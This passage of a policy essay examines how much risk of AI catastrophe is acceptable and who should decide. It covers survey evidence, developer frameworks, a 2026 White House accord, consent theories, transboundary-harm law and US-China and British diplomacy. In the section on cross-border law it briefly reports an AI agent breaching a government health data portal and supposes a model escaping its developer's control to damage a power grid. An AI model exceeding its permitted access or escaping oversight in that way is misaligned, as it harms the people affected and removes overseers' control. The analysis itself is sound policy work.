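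If advanced AI would save the lives of about 0.4 per cent of everyone alive each year, a ten-year delay that cuts the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points is just worthwhile, because it reduces the risk by 0.45 points per year of delay. If the 50-year delay offered the same reduction, it would not be worthwhile, because it would reduce the risk by only 0.09 points per year. A majority still supported it, which suggests that many respondents either expected smaller benefits from AI or weren't doing this kind of calculation.

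### As safe as flying

In the same survey, 94 per cent expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel doesn't report how many of them wanted a stricter standard.

Taken literally, this limit is extremely strict. Noetel puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year. To keep expected deaths from AI at or below that number, the yearly chance of extinction could be no more than about 1 in 55 million, which is close to the least strict end of Russell's proposed range. Yet half of the same sample did not refuse a 1 per cent risk when the benefits were large enough. If that half accepted it, at least 44 per cent of respondents wanted airline-level safety and also accepted a risk far higher than that. They probably took "aviation standards" to mean "very safe", which is a fair reading but doesn't give a numerical limit.

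Noetel's headline figure, that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than Australians expect, depends more on forecasts than on what the 933 Australians said. It uses forecasts of a 2 to 12 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, and a risk of death of 1 in 30 million per flight. His article doesn't show the calculation, but assuming two flights a year and a 2 per cent chance of extinction spread over 75 years roughly reproduces the figure. The annual risk of death would then be about 1 in 15 million from flying and 1 in 3,700 from AI. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity instead, the multiple would fall to about 400, which is still a large gap.

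### One in a million on a percentage scale

Regulators' limits are mostly far below 1 per cent, and ordinary survey questions can't record answers that small. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction "in the next decade or two" by moving a slider that starts at 0 and goes up in steps of 1 per cent. The smallest answer above zero, 1 per cent, is about 1 in 2,000 a year over twenty years, which is five times HSE's ceiling for the public. A respondent who thought the risk was exactly at the ceiling would have to choose between that answer and zero.

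People also seem to use zero to mean "too small to worry about". In *Public opinion about existential risk*, 395 people estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause. The median was 1 per cent for the next 50 years and 5 per cent for the next 100, but the most common answer for both periods was zero, which 134 people gave for the 50-year period. A zero doesn't show whether a person would tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. A few very high answers also pull the average up to 8 per cent, with 6 per cent of people putting the chance of extinction within 50 years at 50 per cent or more.

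Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In October 2025, Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25 per cent said yes. Taken literally, even someone who put the chance at 1 in a million should have said yes. An earlier wave of Noetel's survey, described in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, offered degrees of likelihood and a longer period, and about one in three respondents thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least "moderately likely". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey of AI researchers more broadly, arguing that asking for a probability of extinction is itself suggestive. That is a reason to offer "negligible" or "don't know" as answers, but a question has to mention extinction to measure what people think of it.

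### Who turns up to answer

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much estimates of AI risk can depend on who is surveyed. In March 2026, Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed a survey both before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". The median answer rose from 40 to 60 per cent before the talk to 60 to 80 per cent after it. AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent in response to a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development.

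The same group answered a standard survey question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed, compared with 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of the difference may be due to when the surveys were taken, but people who attend an evening lecture about the end of the world are also not typical of the public.

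People's answers also changed after an hour of discussion. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A limit based on views like these could depend on what people had recently heard about the subject.

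Expert results also depend on which experts are surveyed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas are the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. Many of the Delphi panellists work on AI risk, so their average is probably higher than the whole field's, and it isn't obvious which group's judgement is better.

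### Saying and doing

Survey respondents also lose nothing by stating a preference. The Australians who said they would wait ten years for advanced AI did not have to give up a medicine or a pay rise. People's actual choices involve real trade-offs, but nobody can buy a slower or safer path for AI as a whole, so there are no such choices to check the survey answers against.

A better survey could check whether people's answers depend on the size of the risk. Researchers could describe the same benefits to everyone but randomly assign each person a probability of catastrophe of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, shown as black balls in a very large jar. If refusals fell steadily as the probability fell, the answers would suggest roughly how much risk people would accept. If the same share refused at all three levels, people would be objecting to the gamble itself or to the companies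 taking it, and lowering the probability further would not satisfy them.

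## Who should decide how much risk the world takes?

A good survey could measure how much risk people would accept, but it would not give anyone the right to impose that risk on them. At present a few companies, most of them American, decide how much risk the world takes, while a global catastrophe could kill people in every country.

### Who decides now

Each developer judges whether its models are safe enough, using a framework it wrote. California makes large developers publish their frameworks and follow them, and the European Code of Practice makes signatories justify their limits to the AI Office, but neither sets a maximum risk. According to The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition grew.

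On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) make every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each signatory promises four layers of control:

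- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The outside auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company builds a filter to block 90 per cent of requests for help with a dangerous virus, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works, even though nobody outside the company has judged whether the other 10 per cent is too much. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could get equally good reports for very different levels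 of risk. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories concede that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

### Other possible decision-makers

| Who | Knowledge | Interest | Accountable to | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best on their own models, poor on attackers and rivals | Profit from going ahead | Shareholders, and regulators in part | Days |
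| Regulators | Depends on staff and access | Pressure from ministers and industry | Ministers, legislators, courts | Months |
| Legislatures | Mostly second-hand | Re-election, home companies | Voters at home | Years |
| Courts | What the two sides present | Little | Higher courts | Years, or days for an emergency order |
| Citizens' assemblies | Little at first, more after hearing experts | The same as everyone else's | Nobody formally | Months |
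| International bodies | What member states share | Members' rivalries | Member governments | Years |

Courts are a poor choice for setting limits on the largest risks, because they mostly act after the harm and a company can't pay damages greater than its worth. They are more useful for holding a company to a limit that somebody else has set.

Regulators could learn enough to check developers' estimates, but only if they are funded to do it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

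Legislatures have the best claim to set the limit on risk, because the choice depends on values and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, has similarly said that governments must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). A regulator could then check the risk estimates, and developers could supply the evidence. But legislators answer only to voters in their own country, which is a serious defect when the harm would be worldwide.

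### How the nuclear regulator consulted

The NRC asked the public about its safety goals before it adopted them. In 1981 it held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public-interest groups, and participants in the second discussed a set of proposed goals. The NRC published a draft policy in February 1982, invited written comments on it and held four public meetings that year. The commissioners adopted the final version in 1986.

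The consultation is a useful precedent because it gave people a definite proposal to criticise. Asked whether AI should be "safe", the public will say yes, but people could dispute a draft limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues cite the consultation as evidence that the public can help set a numerical limit.

The precedent also has weaknesses. The participants only advised the commissioners, who made the decision, so nobody living near a reactor could refuse its risk. The process took more than five years, far longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. A consultation on AI would therefore have to set a limit on harm that applied to any model, rather than rules for a particular one. The nuclear consultation was also American, although the danger can cross borders. Four months before the NRC adopted its goals, the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material over much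 of Europe, including countries whose people had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors.

Nobody seems to have asked a citizens' assembly to choose a maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. Public deliberation on AI has mostly concerned other questions. In 2023, eleven randomly selected people formed a People's Panel on AI to follow the events around Britain's first AI safety summit. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 which principles a chatbot should follow.

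A citizens' assembly could help decide how much AI risk to accept if it had time to learn what the risk estimates mean. Ireland's assembly on abortion heard from experts and campaigners before recommending a change to the constitution. Parliament then put the question to a referendum in 2018, so voters made the final decision.

### People with no vote

Even a conscientious national regulator would accept too much risk if it protected only its own citizens. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, but nearly four in five people live elsewhere. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction amounts to about 820,000 expected deaths a year, of which about 34,000 are American. At the US transport department's value of $14.2 million per life, removing that risk is worth about $480 billion a year if an agency counts only Americans and $11.6 trillion if it counts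 everyone. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $1 trillion a year would be worth its cost only if the agency counted people in other countries.

The benefits of AI may be less widespread than the risks. When the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models, it caused "a major panic" among people outside the United States who work on AI, Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. Other countries can lose access to a model through a decision in Washington and still be in danger if the model goes wrong.

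### Can people agree to a risk they can't escape?

Consent normally justifies exposing someone to danger. A patient in a drug trial learns the risks, can refuse and can leave at any time. This doesn't work for a risk that reaches everyone, because one person's refusal would block the project for 8.2 billion people, and children and future generations can't answer. Staying put doesn't count as agreement either, since people who object to the risk from AI have nowhere to go to escape it. The philosopher David Hume made a similar argument about government in 1748. He compared people who supposedly consent to a government by remaining in their country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea.

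Requiring the actual consent of everyone put at risk would also forbid coal power stations, air travel and almost everything else that puts strangers in slight danger. Voting is the usual substitute, and democracies do impose risks on minorities that voted against them. But majority rule is easier to defend when the losers can win a later vote and reverse the decision, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

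Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what reasonable people would agree to. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone in society, who would pick whatever made people best off on average. Using Jones's model, such a chooser could accept a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction for faster growth. A chooser who looked only at the worst outcome, as John Rawls proposed for choosing a society's basic rules, would reject even a tiny risk if refusing it left humanity safe. Both choosers have the same evidence, so the answer depends on which one we imagine. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so an estimate of what people would have signed doesn't bind them.

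### Payment and fair exchange

Another approach is for developers to compensate people for bearing the risk. They would have to pay in advance, because nobody could pay the victims after an extinction. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the price depends heavily on the probability of extinction.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Payment per person | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 95 (Hubinger's estimate, converted) | $149,000 | $1,230 trillion |
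| 1 in 10,000 (HSE's ceiling for the public) | $1,420 | $11.6 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's looser limit) | 14 cents | $1.2 billion |

The first sum is about ten times the world's yearly income. The last is affordable, which suggests that compensation could work for very small risks. But the value of a statistical life rises with income, so using local estimates would make it cheaper to endanger Malawians than Americans. And a person who receives 14 cents hasn't agreed to the risk. The payment is like a government's compulsory purchase of a house, where the owner gets the money whether or not she wants to sell.

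The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. Without exceptions, this right would make ordinary life impossible, so he allows exposing a person to a risk when this is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive, and the same rules apply to all of them.

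Frontier AI doesn't yet meet this condition. A farmer in Malawi bears the same risk of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco, imposes no comparable risk in return, and may get little of the benefit. For frontier AI to meet the condition, poorer countries would need reliable access to the models and the medicines they help to discover, and a part in making the rules. Of these positions, Hansson's seems the most useful for AI because governments could partly satisfy it without everyone's agreement. But a fair system could still be far too dangerous, so the size of the risk also needs a limit.

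Contractualists come closer to supplying one. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. The test compares individual complaints without adding them up. Johann Frick (2015) defends applying it to each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose a vaccine kills one recipient in a million and saves one in a thousand. No recipient can reasonably reject it in advance, even though it will kill ten people if 10 million take it.

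Under contractualism, the decisive complaint about AI would probably come from someone with little to gain. A dying patient might accept a 1 per cent risk for the chance of a cure, but a healthy young person in a country without access could reasonably reject it. The permitted risk would then depend on whoever has the worst balance of risk and benefit, and sharing the benefits more widely would raise it. But contractualism considers each person's complaint separately, so a complaint is no stronger when more people are at risk. The result is a limit on individual risk much like HSE's, with the same weaknesses when the risk is extinction.

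Most official limits rest on none of these theories. Koessler and colleagues say that risk limits draw most strongly on utility, because they concern outcomes and general welfare more than procedures or individual liberty, though regulators rarely state which principle they are using. Limits can include other principles too. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for particularly vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

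### The law on harm across borders

International law already restricts the dangers that one state may create for another. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms in Washington State. It ruled in 1941 that no state may permit activity on its territory that causes serious injury by fumes in another. Under the wider rule that grew out of such cases, the duty of prevention, a state must take reasonable precautions, including against harm by private companies, but it isn't automatically responsible for every accident.

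The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spelled out this duty in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. A state must require authorisation for such an activity, assess the risk and notify the states that the activity could harm. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before it decides. The states should seek a fair balance of their interests, but if they fail to agree, the first state may go ahead without the others' consent as long as it takes their interests into account.

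These articles cover AI only in part, because they apply to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". According to the commission's commentary, they cover the danger that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the danger that somebody uses the weapons in a war. By analogy, they probably wouldn't cover a terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen. They are more likely to cover a model that escaped its developer's control and damaged another country's power grid, though lawyers could dispute whether software spreading over a network is a physical consequence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports a smaller cross-border case in which, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there.

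The articles are also not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law, which courts have mostly developed in environmental cases. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that states must assess the environmental effects of industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border. Its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases, even though no single country causes all the harm. This would help to rebut a government's claim that its developers should be excused because each model adds little risk.

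The Espoo Convention of 1991 also lets the public comment on risky projects in other countries. Before a member state approves a listed project, such as a nuclear power station or a large dam, it must notify the member states that could suffer significant harm, consult them and let their public comment on the same terms as its own. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had broken these rules by not notifying countries that the Hinkley Point C reactors might affect. Britain had considered significant effects abroad unlikely.

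AI training isn't on the list, though members can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were. The larger obstacle is that the United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and China isn't a member. A similar agreement for AI could require a developer to publish its risk assessment before a very large training run, so that people in Brazil or Kenya could comment. Six months would be a long time to wait for each model, so governments would probably have to consult on a year's planned development at once.

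### A veto for every state?

A rule requiring every state's consent would give each of the UN's 193 members a veto. A government could use its veto to extract money, protect its own industry or hold back a rival. It also might not speak for its people, since many governments have never won a free election.

If advanced AI could halve the death rate, such a veto would also lead to about 30 million more deaths for each year of delay, most of them outside the country that refused. People who might have been cured haven't consented to the delay either. This is a sound argument against a universal veto, but it doesn't show that the present arrangement is legitimate. The companies' decisions also bind people who never agreed to them, and the companies profit from those decisions.

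Some arrangements fall between giving everyone a veto and letting a few companies decide. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members can vote to tighten the schedule for cutting a chemical they already control. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing members and most of the developed ones, and the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. The same rule for an AI limit would prevent one state from blocking a decision and rich states from making it alone. But it would depend on the main producers joining, and they might refuse to join without a veto.

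### What governments did in 2026

The United States and China have taken some first steps. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two governments expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and would alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

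The channel needs its own threshold for alerts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An alert threshold determines when one government calls the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit how likely a disaster may be beforehand.

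Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", although Trump said they had not discussed a definition of superintelligence. The clearest result concerned military AI. Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese state news agency's account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more broadly for AI to remain under human control. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same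 city.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government's AI Security Institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute's letter also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four guardrails:

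- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

*العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes the aim as internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk. That goes further than the four guardrails, none of which specifies a likelihood or severity of harm. The institute has promised to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could in principle contain a limit.

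Britain is seeking this agreement before it legislates at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the United States and China. A person familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", according to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Such a coalition could set a limit for models sold in its own markets, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model at home.

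In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the principles for legislation in Amodei's November sequel, which include risk assessments, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. World leaders also called for a slower pace at the UN. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *Statement* but asked for practical solutions. Slowing down gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but it doesn't determine how low the risk must be before development continues.

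Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only after a crisis. The history of nuclear power partly supports this. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. But the disaster didn't lead to a binding international limit on the chance of a meltdown, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves each state responsible for the safety of its own reactors.
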